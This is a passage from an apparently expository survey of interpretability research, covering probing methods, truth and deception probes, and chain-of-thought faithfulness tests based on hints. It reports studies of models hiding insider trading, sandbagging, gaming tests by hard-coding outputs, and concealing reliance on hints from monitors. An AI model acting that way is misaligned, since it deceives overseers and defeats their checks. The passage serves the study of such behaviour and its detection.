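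Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many levels. Biologists may study ecosystems, organs or molecules, and none of these levels is more mechanistic than the others, so a researcher who studies patterns across thousands of neurons is still looking for mechanisms. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying such patterns through representation engineering, which treats them as the basic units and aims to identify, amplify or suppress traits such as honesty. So they oppose reading models from the bottom up, but they don't think that distributed representations are unreadable. Anthropic's vector for recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is close to what they had in mind, since finding it required no account of individual neurons.

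Their other argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can work with should ideally fit in a paragraph, which is less than a billionth of the size. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that much of the complexity handles edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. They quote Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. They conclude that an explanation short enough to grasp will leave out the edge cases, which are often where the risks are. There are also theorems about what simplified explanations must get wrong.

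Requiring an explanation to fit in one paragraph is too strict. Nobody can hold all of biology in mind, but a biologist can look up what a particular enzyme does. Interpretability could produce a similar library, in which the entry for the Dallas prompt would take one sentence. The library would not solve the problem of edge cases, because somebody would have to consult the right entry before the model did something dangerous, and people can't look up a situation they have not foreseen. This difficulty is serious, but it comes from the model's size, since a terabyte of perfectly labelled neurons would take just as long to read.

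Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months analysing the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those components did worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved. This is good evidence that such work is laborious and can yield only partial explanations, but much weaker evidence that a fuller explanation is impossible.

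### Computational irreducibility

An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between. A process is computationally irreducible if it allows no such shortcut, so that the only way to learn its future state is to let it run. According to Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Stephen Wolfram argues that forcing machine learning to be understandable would cut it off from the power of such processes. The argument against detailed interpretability runs as follows:

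1. An advanced AI agent and its environment probably form an irreducible system, as ecosystems and brains seem to.
2. Nobody can predict an irreducible system in detail without running it.
3. Predicting the agent's behaviour from its internal activity would require a shortcut of this kind.

Therefore even a detailed reading of the internals will not reliably predict what the agent does in new situations.

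The first premise is an analogy, and no one has shown that it holds for a particular language model. Coarse predictions can also be possible when detailed ones are not. An ecologist who cannot say which tree will fill a gap in a forest can still predict roughly which species the forest will contain. Knowing that a model has recognised a test is similarly coarse information, but it can be useful. Explanation is also easier than prediction. People can often work out why an ecosystem changed even when nobody could have forecast the change.

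Developers also cannot always find out how a model will behave by running it. They cannot stage a real catastrophe to see whether a model would cause it, and a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it. Evidence from a model's internals is most useful in these cases.

Irreducibility has no special connection with distributed codes either. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid is on or off, and its next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The rules are short, and anyone can read the state of every cell. Yet mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can determine whether a given starting pattern will eventually die out.

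### Capabilities that rules do not capture

Cheng makes a bolder claim, that the valuable capabilities of language models are the very ones that nobody can fully explain. His argument compares language models with expert systems, the programs of the 1980s for which engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules. It is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
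2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities lie in whatever the rules leave out.

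The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. The fourth step is true of the systems that engineers wrote by hand. The third step covers every possible set of readable rules, including enormous sets that researchers might extract from a trained model. The failures of the 1980s are not evidence about those enormous sets. A computer also runs a language model as a series of discrete instructions on numbers of limited precision, so a complete set of rules exists, but it is far too long for anyone to understand.

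The conclusion would not follow even if the proof worked. If every readable set of rules leaves something out, different sets may leave out different things, and the omissions may not be valuable. Researchers might explain each important capability separately without having a complete account of the model. Cheng accepts that partial explanations have scientific and safety value.

His deeper reason is that skilled knowledge involves continuous coupling, in which the best setting of each variable depends on all the others. He illustrates it with Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The right angle for Ding's wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used a moment ago. Cheng thinks no manual, however long, could capture this continuous skill, because a manual consists of discrete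 rules.

Coupling makes a system harder to describe but does not rule out a short description. In Newton's theory of gravity, every planet continuously pulls on every other, yet a few equations describe the whole system. Cheng also overstates how tightly coupled a language model is when he describes billions of parameters as influencing one another simultaneously, with no clear causal chain. Some connectionist networks do compute by letting units adjust one another until the network settles. But in a transformer, the parameters stay fixed while the model runs, and each layer uses only what earlier layers have computed, so the causal order is known exactly, even though the number of causes is enormous.

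### Whether size or distribution is to blame

These arguments repeatedly involve size, so testing it separately is useful. Researchers and philosophers have blamed the opacity of deep networks on five common properties. One way to test a property is to add it to a model that people already understand and see whether they still understand it. Suitable starting models include a small decision tree, a short series of nested if-then questions, and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which learns how strongly each feature counts for or against a verdict and combines the results. The table shows whether each property is enough to produce either kind of opacity.

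| Property | Meaning | Inference-opaque? | Training-opaque? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has a vast number of parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | It computes with continuous values | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Its outputs are not simple weighted sums of its inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Its internal variables have no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | It learns from small batches of data in a particular order | No | Yes, unless the order makes no difference to the result |

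Size alone can make a model inference-opaque, since nobody could follow a decision tree with a million nested questions. Such a tree would still not be training-opaque, because each question reflects simple statistics of the data. Continuity does not explain opacity, because Naive Bayes uses continuous probabilities without being opaque, and this counts against Cheng's diagnosis. Nonlinearity does not explain it either, because small decision trees are nonlinear and easy to follow, and the ReLU function is no harder to understand than a tax that applies only above a certain income.

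Incrementality affects only a model's history. Two networks with identical weights are equally interpretable, even if one acquired them through training and the other by chance. But when the order of the training data affects the final weights, a person who does not know that order cannot explain how the weights came about.

Distribution is not one of the five. The closest is instrumentality, since a hidden unit usually responds to a mixture of inputs that nobody chose or named. Small mixtures are easy to understand, as with mass, which is volume multiplied by density. Mixtures become hard to understand when they involve thousands of inputs, so the problem is again size. This analysis therefore supports the view that models are opaque because they are large, but not the view that every distributed code is opaque.

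The two views differ on Network A. It has only 73 numbers, so a patient person could work out any of its answers by hand, but it has no obvious part for each belief. Someone who did the arithmetic might still not know why the network accepts "Cats have legs". They could, however, try every possible change to a single weight or unit and look for a pattern, which is hopeless in a model with billions of parameters.

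Distribution can still make the problem of size much worse. Suppose that 20 neurons, each on or off, represent 20 yes-or-no features. A reader needs only 20 labels if each neuron stands for one feature, but needs a table of 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, if the network uses a dense code with an arbitrary pattern for every combination of features. Counting neurons would not reveal this difference, because both codes use 20. The arbitrary code would also be hard for the network to use, since its later layers would have to decode the same table, and it would not generalise from chimpanzees to gorillas. Training is therefore likely to avoid the least readable codes, but the codes it finds may still be hard for people to read.

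## Whether a successful probe shows what the model uses

Researchers can use probes to check, with little compute, whether the codes a model learns in training are readable in practice. But they usually train probes to learn how a model works, which requires knowing whether the model uses the properties a probe can decode.

### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the method to image classifiers. For an activation h, a linear probe computes

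p = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a matrix with one row of weights per class, and b is a list with one constant per class. Together they produce a score for each class, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

Training adjusts W and b to minimize the average of −log p for the correct class. This problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The network itself never changes, and Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers.

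In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the error rate of linear probes fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the sixteenth, improving at almost every step. The categories became easier to classify with a linear probe as a by-product of training the last layer, although nobody had trained the middle layers for this.

In a smaller early experiment on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% over the first layers. The network's random weights had rearranged the pixels into a form that suited the probe. A high score may therefore be weak evidence of what a network has learned.

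### Whether the probe learned the task itself

A probe has its own weights and training data, so it might learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this risk in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used ELMo, a language model that predates the widespread use of transformers and gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

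The control task assigns each distinct word a random tag and uses that tag wherever the word appears. For example, "cat" might always be tagged as a verb and "run" as a comma. No rule of English predicts these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
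|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large one can memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that the vectors are organised by part of speech. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

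Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Since many words have only one part of speech, a probe that recognises the word can often guess the tag.

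Researchers still use such controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled versions.

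Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real tags, but not that it did. If a vector identifies its word, it also contains the information needed for the control task, because the word determines the random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether randomness really keeps this information out of the representation, because its method, which probes a model by prompting it, scored 74.48% on random tags.

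### What the input already contains

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. People often describe probing as a way to find out how much information a representation contains about a property. The standard measure of this is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the average uncertainty about the tag T, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation R. Let S be the original sentence. The argument is short:

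1. The network computes R from S, and no computation can add information about the tags, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R).
2. If no two inputs produce the same vectors, someone could in principle work backwards from R to S.
3. So R contains at least as much information about the tags as S does, and I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).

If different sentences always produce different vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentences do. This condition is plausible because vectors have so much room to differ. A perfect probe would then show how well English sentences determine parts of speech, and nothing about the network. An untrained network would meet the condition too, so its vectors would contain just as much information about grammar as a trained network's.

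Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers who want to measure information should use the most powerful probe they can. They tested deep probes on BERT, a transformer that reads the context on both sides of each word, and on fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and to 0.23 given BERT's, so BERT's use of context removed only another 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. In six of eleven languages BERT came out slightly behind fastText, which should be impossible if its vectors identify the words. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to limited training data. Their perfect probe was an idealisation, and even with strong real probes, some information was harder to extract than other information.

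They accepted that ease of extraction might be what researchers care about, and called for a definition of it. Alain and Bengio had already illustrated the difference between the amount of information and how easily it can be extracted, by comparing a photograph of a lion with the contents of an image file printed as hexadecimal code. The printout contains more information, but a person could recognize the lion quickly only from the photograph.

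The same distinction justifies a limited kind of probing, because a network's later layers can't perfectly extract the information they receive either. If a linear probe for a property fails at layer 2 and succeeds at layer 20, the layers between have made the property linearly decodable, even though the total information about it need not have changed.

### Measuring how easily a probe learns

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure of how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If Bob's probe gives the correct label a probability p, Alice needs about −log₂ p bits to send it. That is about 5.5 bits if the probe gives 45 labels equal probability, but only 0.15 bits if it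 gives the correct label a probability of 0.9.

Bob does not start with a trained probe, and the measure charges for this. In the simpler of their two versions, Alice sends a small first block of labels at full price. She and Bob train identical probes on that block, use them to send the next one more cheaply, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations)

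where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of classes, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns from few examples yields a short message. A probe that has to memorise thousands of arbitrary facts yields a long one, however accurate it is in the end.

The clearest case came from ELMo's lowest layer, which holds word vectors without any context. A large probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so judged by accuracy alone, the random tags appeared to be better represented. But the real tags had a shorter message length, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but their message length was never shorter.

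Description length also separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy did. When Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices, the accuracy of part-of-speech probes on the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description length grew by about half, from 192 kilobits to 294.

Measuring description length addresses the concern that a probe succeeds by learning the property itself rather than by finding it in the activations. If a short message is enough to encode the labels given the activations, the activations have a regular structure that lines up with the property, but the network may never use that structure.

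### Decodable properties that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They designed the data so that a particular property was useless for the task, then probed the models for that property. For one version, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

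A probe could still identify the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy from the model whose training data did not vary in tense, compared with 82.9% from a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would give 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that both models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was nearly the same whether or not the training data varied in tense.

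They then built an artificial task in which a model had to check whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at a random place in half of the strings, independently of the answer. A probe could detect the inserted letter well above chance, so the model had retained some noise. Models with smaller hidden layers retained less of it. A network with spare capacity seems to keep information it doesn't need.

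The models in these experiments were small and predate modern language models, and a network that predicts text has some use for almost any property of language. Tense, for instance, clearly helps predict the next word. But the experiments show that being able to decode a property from a network is not enough to establish that the network uses it.

One response is to ask how much of the activation a property accounts for. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual direction of probing with an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from a list of known features. They then leave out one kind of feature at a time and measure the increase in unexplained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the probe fails to reproduce.

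Conventional probes, which predict a property from activations, and encoding probes, which reconstruct activations from properties, can give different results. In a speech model fine-tuned to transcribe words, a conventional probe could identify the speaker from the top layers better than a simple baseline, but leaving speaker identity out of the encoding probe made little difference to the reconstruction. The encoding probe also helps separate correlated properties. In BERT, leaving out grammatical features made the reconstruction worse even when the probe still had the word vectors, so grammar was not just a side effect of word identity. However, a property can account for a tiny share of the activation and still determine the output. Shen and colleagues note that their method is observational and does not establish cause.

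Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) connect decodability with what a model is disposed to say. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, they studied two language models reasoning about moves through a maze. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a linear map from an activation to the words that activation tends to make the model say later. They called an activation loud for direction if the lens gave a high total probability to direction words such as "left".

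Dimofte and colleagues trained linear probes at random positions to predict GPT-OSS-20B's current choice of move. The probes were 75% accurate at loud positions and 66% accurate at random ones, where guessing would give 25%. The pattern held after the researchers removed direction words and their neighbours, and also when the probes predicted which side of the maze the goal was on. It did not hold when they ranked positions by loudness for an unrelated topic. Information about direction was thus easiest to decode where the model was inclined to talk about direction, as one would expect if the model were using that information. But the researchers explicitly make no causal claim, and they studied only one kind of task.

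### Removing a property

To show that a model uses a property, researchers have to change it. If a probe reads the property along a direction w of length 1, the following projection removes it:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). The reading w·h is 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new reading is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the probe can no longer separate the classes. The researcher passes h′ to the rest of the network and checks whether the network performs worse.

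Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to the final layer of BERT. One projection was rarely enough, because a new probe could often find the same property along another direction. So they trained a probe, removed its directions, and repeated the process on what remained until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common class. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

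In this test, BERT could see the word it was predicting, and it normally got 94% right. Removing information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut this to 62%, while the random control left it at 90%. A probe could detect the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but removing that information improved BERT's predictions by 0.2 points. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal reduced BERT's accuracy.

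Some of the damage came from the method, however. To erase dependency labels, which record grammatical relations such as subject and object, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from vectors of only 768 numbers, leaving very little of the activation. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) later replicated the work and compared this procedure with more precise ones in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Mean projection, the simplest, takes the average activation of each class, subtracts the average of all the others, and removes the resulting direction. Dependency labels have 41 classes, so it removes only 41 directions. The table gives BERT's word accuracy, in per cent, after each kind of removal.

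| Property | Repeated probes: property removed | Repeated probes: random directions removed | Mean projection: property removed | Mean projection: random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With the original method, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property in two cases out of three, so those two results are not evidence that BERT uses the property. With mean projection, removing the property did more harm in every case. The results therefore still support the claim that BERT uses grammar, but the effect of removing dependency labels shrank from about 85 percentage points to 15.

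Even a precise removal of one property can also remove others correlated with it. To check for this, both teams gave the true labels back to the network, retrained its final stage and measured how much performance recovered. After mean projection, accuracy rose to about 97% for all three properties. This supports the idea that accuracy had fallen because the labels were missing, although the retraining may also have compensated for other damage.

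### Rewriting a board position

Removing something from a network shows at most that the network needs it. Replacing one value with another and predicting exactly how the output will change is more convincing. In a well-known experiment of this kind, described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, written as lists of squares. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

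Non-linear probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers chose a square, adjusted the activations until the probe read the opposite colour, and let the computation continue. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal, and the model's predictions shifted to fit the edited board. They should have stayed the same if the model had merely stored the board as a by-product, and random damage to the activations could hardly have produced the correct new moves. The average number of errors, counted against the legal moves on the edited board, fell from about 2.7 to about 0.1. The edits worked even for positions that could never arise in a real game.

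The model plays both sides in turn, and in 2023 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that it records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Earlier linear probes had tried to read whether a square was black or white, and their poor results had suggested that the model stored the board in a non-linear form. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "theirs" on White's, so colour is an exclusive-or of two simpler facts, which a linear probe misses. Once the researchers relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" and "empty", linear probes read them almost perfectly, and adding or subtracting the probe's directions was enough to edit the model's representation of the board.

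The representation was linear, but the researchers had probed for it using the wrong categories. The mistake was easy to correct because Othello's rules are known, every square has a definite state, and there are few other ways to describe a board.

### Probes for truth and deception

A lie detector for language models would need a probe for truth, which is hard to define. Several teams have trained probes on lists of true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and reported high accuracy. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested two such methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Probes trained on ordinary statements often did no better than chance, and sometimes worse, on the same statements with a "not" inserted, although a probe that detects truth should work on both.

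Their conceptual objection is harder to answer. A probe learns whatever separates the list of true statements from the list of false ones, and many properties do that. The true statements may also be the ones that most people believe, or that an encyclopaedia contains. Higher accuracy on the same lists would not show which property the probe had found. Researchers would need statements that have one of these properties but not the others, and nobody has the correct labels for superhuman knowledge or a model's private plans.

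The problem with negation, at least, turned out to have an explanation. In *Truth is Universal*, published in 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler described the activations for simple statements with two directions:

h ≈ μ + τg + τpq

Here μ is an average activation, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction g separates true from false in both kinds of sentence, while the effect of q reverses under negation. In affirmative statements, truth always appears along g + q, so a probe trained only on those will tend to read that sum. For a negated statement, its reading is

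τ(g − q)·(g + q) = τ(|g|² − |q|²)

If g and q are equally long, the reading is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If q is longer, the probe's answers are reversed. Training on both affirmative and negated statements isolates g and largely solves the problem. The activations already contained a truth direction that works for negated statements too, but the original training data was not varied enough to single it out.

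*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) provides some causal evidence for such directions. Marks and Tegmark found that shifting activations along a truth direction could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This partly meets Levinstein and Herrmann's demand that the model use the state a probe detects. But it doesn't distinguish truth from other properties that would have the same effect on simple facts.

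Deception differs from falsehood, because a model can say something false by mistake and can mislead people with carefully chosen truths. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues studied deception in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on simple material, such as answers to factual questions under instructions to be honest or dishonest, and tested them on more realistic cases, in which the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous abilities. They scored each response by averaging the probe's scores for its tokens.

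The probe scored a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one 96% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the test. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. This is impressive transfer from such simple training data. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, however, the probe would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive responses in a million but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so roughly 99% of its alarms would be false. The researchers judged that its performance was not good enough for a robust defence.

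It is also uncertain what the probe detects. In these tests, a person reading the whole transcript could usually tell that the model was being deceptive, so the probe might be responding to text about deception rather than to an intention to deceive. Later in 2025, Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues tested this kind of transfer more broadly in *Liars' Bench*, using more than 72,000 honest and dishonest responses from four models. The methods they tried, including probes, consistently missed some kinds of lie and did especially badly when the transcript alone did not reveal whether the model was lying. Reading the model's internals would be most valuable in these cases, since a person could catch the other lies by reading the text.

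A probe that works on one model doesn't automatically carry over to a larger one. Its weights refer to the coordinates of one network, so developers have to train and test a new probe for each model. If the new model recognises their tests, the labels they base on its behaviour may be wrong.

### Whether the method or the code is at fault

What a probe has to establish depends on its purpose. Someone who worries that a speech model leaks its users' identities needs to know only that a probe can recover them, whether or not the model uses them. A monitor may not need to detect a cause of the behavior it watches for either. A smoke detector works because fires reliably produce smoke, even though smoke does not cause fire. A deception probe could work the same way, as long as the pattern it reads continues to accompany deception. *Liars' Bench* suggests that the pattern already fails to accompany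 some kinds of lie.

To support a claim about how the model works, a probe should beat a suitable control, and intervening along its directions should change the output in a way the researcher predicted in advance. Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intervention: removing a property tests whether the model needs it, and patching it in tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour. The Othello edits come closest to meeting this standard. No probe for deception has met it across the range of situations where developers would want to rely on one.

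Many of the failures came from the method. A large probe memorised random tags, a crude projection removed most of an activation, and a list of facts contained no negations. In each case, better tools or data fixed at least part of the problem without changing the network. This counts against treating a probe's failure as evidence that a network is unreadable.

Other failures come from the code. Networks keep information they don't need, and improving the classifier won't stop a probe from finding it. Superposition also limits how cleanly anyone can remove a property. In the example of the three arrows at 120 degrees in a plane, projecting out the direction for concept A shortens the arrows for B and C by 13% each and leaves them pointing in exactly opposite directions, so they now cancel when both are active. A network with one neuron per concept would not have this problem. In a language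 model with thousands of dimensions, the overlaps are usually much smaller, as the mild effect of removing random directions from BERT suggests, but they rarely vanish.

Neither problem makes a property impossible to read. The harder limitation is that a probe can only test for the distinctions in its labels. The Othello model's linear encoding of the board looked non-linear until someone thought to label the pieces "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, a guess that was possible because people already understood the game. Nobody has a comparable list of the terms in which a language model might represent a plan to deceive its developers.

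## Whether written reasoning reports the computation behind an answer

A chain of thought doesn't depend on labels chosen in advance, so it might describe a plan that no researcher had thought to probe for. But the text may not accurately reflect the computation behind the answer, and several groups of researchers have tried to measure how often it is unfaithful.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

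Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the computation behind it. It differs from monitorability, which is how well someone reading the chain of thought can detect a particular property, such as a hidden motive. A text can do well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests writes in its chain of thought that it will hard-code the expected outputs to make the program faster, but it does so because it can't solve the problem. The stated reason is false, yet anyone who reads the text can see the cheating. Now suppose a model gives three reasons that did affect its decision to reject a loan application, but omits a fourth, the applicant's postcode. Everything it wrote is accurate, and a monitor looking for discrimination by neighbourhood will find nothing. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Meek and colleagues observed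 this kind of omission in real models, which could appear faithful and still be hard to monitor.

Nobody can measure faithfulness directly without already knowing the computation, so most experiments look for one particular mismatch. Researchers introduce something that influences the answer and check whether it appears in the written reasoning.

### The hint test

The best-known experiment of this kind has four steps:

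1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the hint.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and the hint makes it change its answer on 200 of them. If it acknowledges the hint in 50 of those 200, its acknowledgment rate is 25%. The other 800 cases don't count, because the hint may have had no effect on them.

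Some switches happen by chance, since a model that samples its tokens doesn't always give the same answer twice. If 20 of the 200 answers would have changed anyway, the hint caused only 180 switches, and the rate is nearer 28%. The simple rate also has a loophole. A model that blamed the hint every time, even when the hint had made no difference, would score 100%. Some researchers therefore give the chain of thought to a monitor, usually another language model, and combine two numbers into a score called the G-mean:

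G-mean = √(TPR × TNR)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of uninfluenced answers that it doesn't flag. A monitor with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 90% scores √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.85. If the model's reasoning always attributes the answer to the hint, the monitor flags every answer, so its TNR and its score are both zero.

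Young traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 tested models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They biased their prompts, for example by making the answers in the worked examples follow a positional pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. The models shifted their answers towards the bias but gave other reasons in their explanations.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models, using six types of hint. Such models learn to write a long chain of thought before answering through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

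Chen and colleagues also found that further reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, made the chains of thought somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

A model that doesn't mention one hint may still be able to report others. Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young also describes, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This may be because a harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the puzzle, which gives the model something to write about, while a helpful hint fits the puzzle.

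### Twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The 498 questions came from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Young set the models to choose the most probable token every time, which limits how often answers change by chance.

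The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The low rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 therefore do not hold for all reasoning models, although the two studies scored the text differently, so their percentages are not strictly comparable.

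Many reasoning models produce two texts, a long stretch of "thinking" and a shorter answer for the user. Young (2026) searched both texts for keywords such as "professor" and "leaked" in a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*. The table covers the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted wrong answer.

| | Keyword in the answer | No keyword in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword in the thinking text | 32.4% | 55.4% |
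| No keyword in the thinking text | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the hints' influence. The extreme case is GPT-OSS-120B, which used a keyword in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 answers. Reading only the answers would also reverse some comparisons between models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgement rate in the first study, but in 92.5% of cases the keywords appeared only in its thinking text, compared with 32.6% for Seed-1.6-Flash, which had the lowest acknowledgement rate.

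The kind of hint mattered too.

| Hint | Cases | Keyword only in the thinking text |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier answer to stay consistent with | 652 | 72.2% |
| Leaked or unauthorised information | 3,239 | 62.7% |
| Information about the grading | 2,854 | 56.2% |
| Metadata | 1,538 | 55.4% |
| A visual pattern | 186 | 40.9% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,037 | 38.7% |

Models were more likely to acknowledge deferring to a professor than using leaked information, as a person might be. This fits the idea that they have learned what is respectable to say in an answer. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised, but the evidence for this is weak. A short answer leaves out most of what thousands of tokens of thinking contain, embarrassing or not. Some of the keywords, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", can also appear in a long text that never refers to the hint.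 The second study also counts every case in which a model chose the hinted wrong answer, so it may include mistakes the model would have made without the hint.

### How much the judge changes the result

Different methods of judging whether a text acknowledges a hint can give different results. Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall acknowledgment rates that spanned 12.9 percentage points. In some comparisons, the choice of method changed the rate by as much as 30 points. For hints about a professor's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

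These hints also show why the methods disagree. Claude Sonnet 4, judging the full chains of thought, found that the models acknowledged the professor's influence only 53.9% of the time, one of the lowest rates for any hint. In Young's keyword search, the same kind of hint appeared to be acknowledged most often, with no keyword in either text in only 2.4% of cases. If a model writes "The professor suggests C, but let me work it out," and then finds reasons for C, the keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement. A stricter judge may not, since the model mentioned the professor but presented its conclusion as independent.

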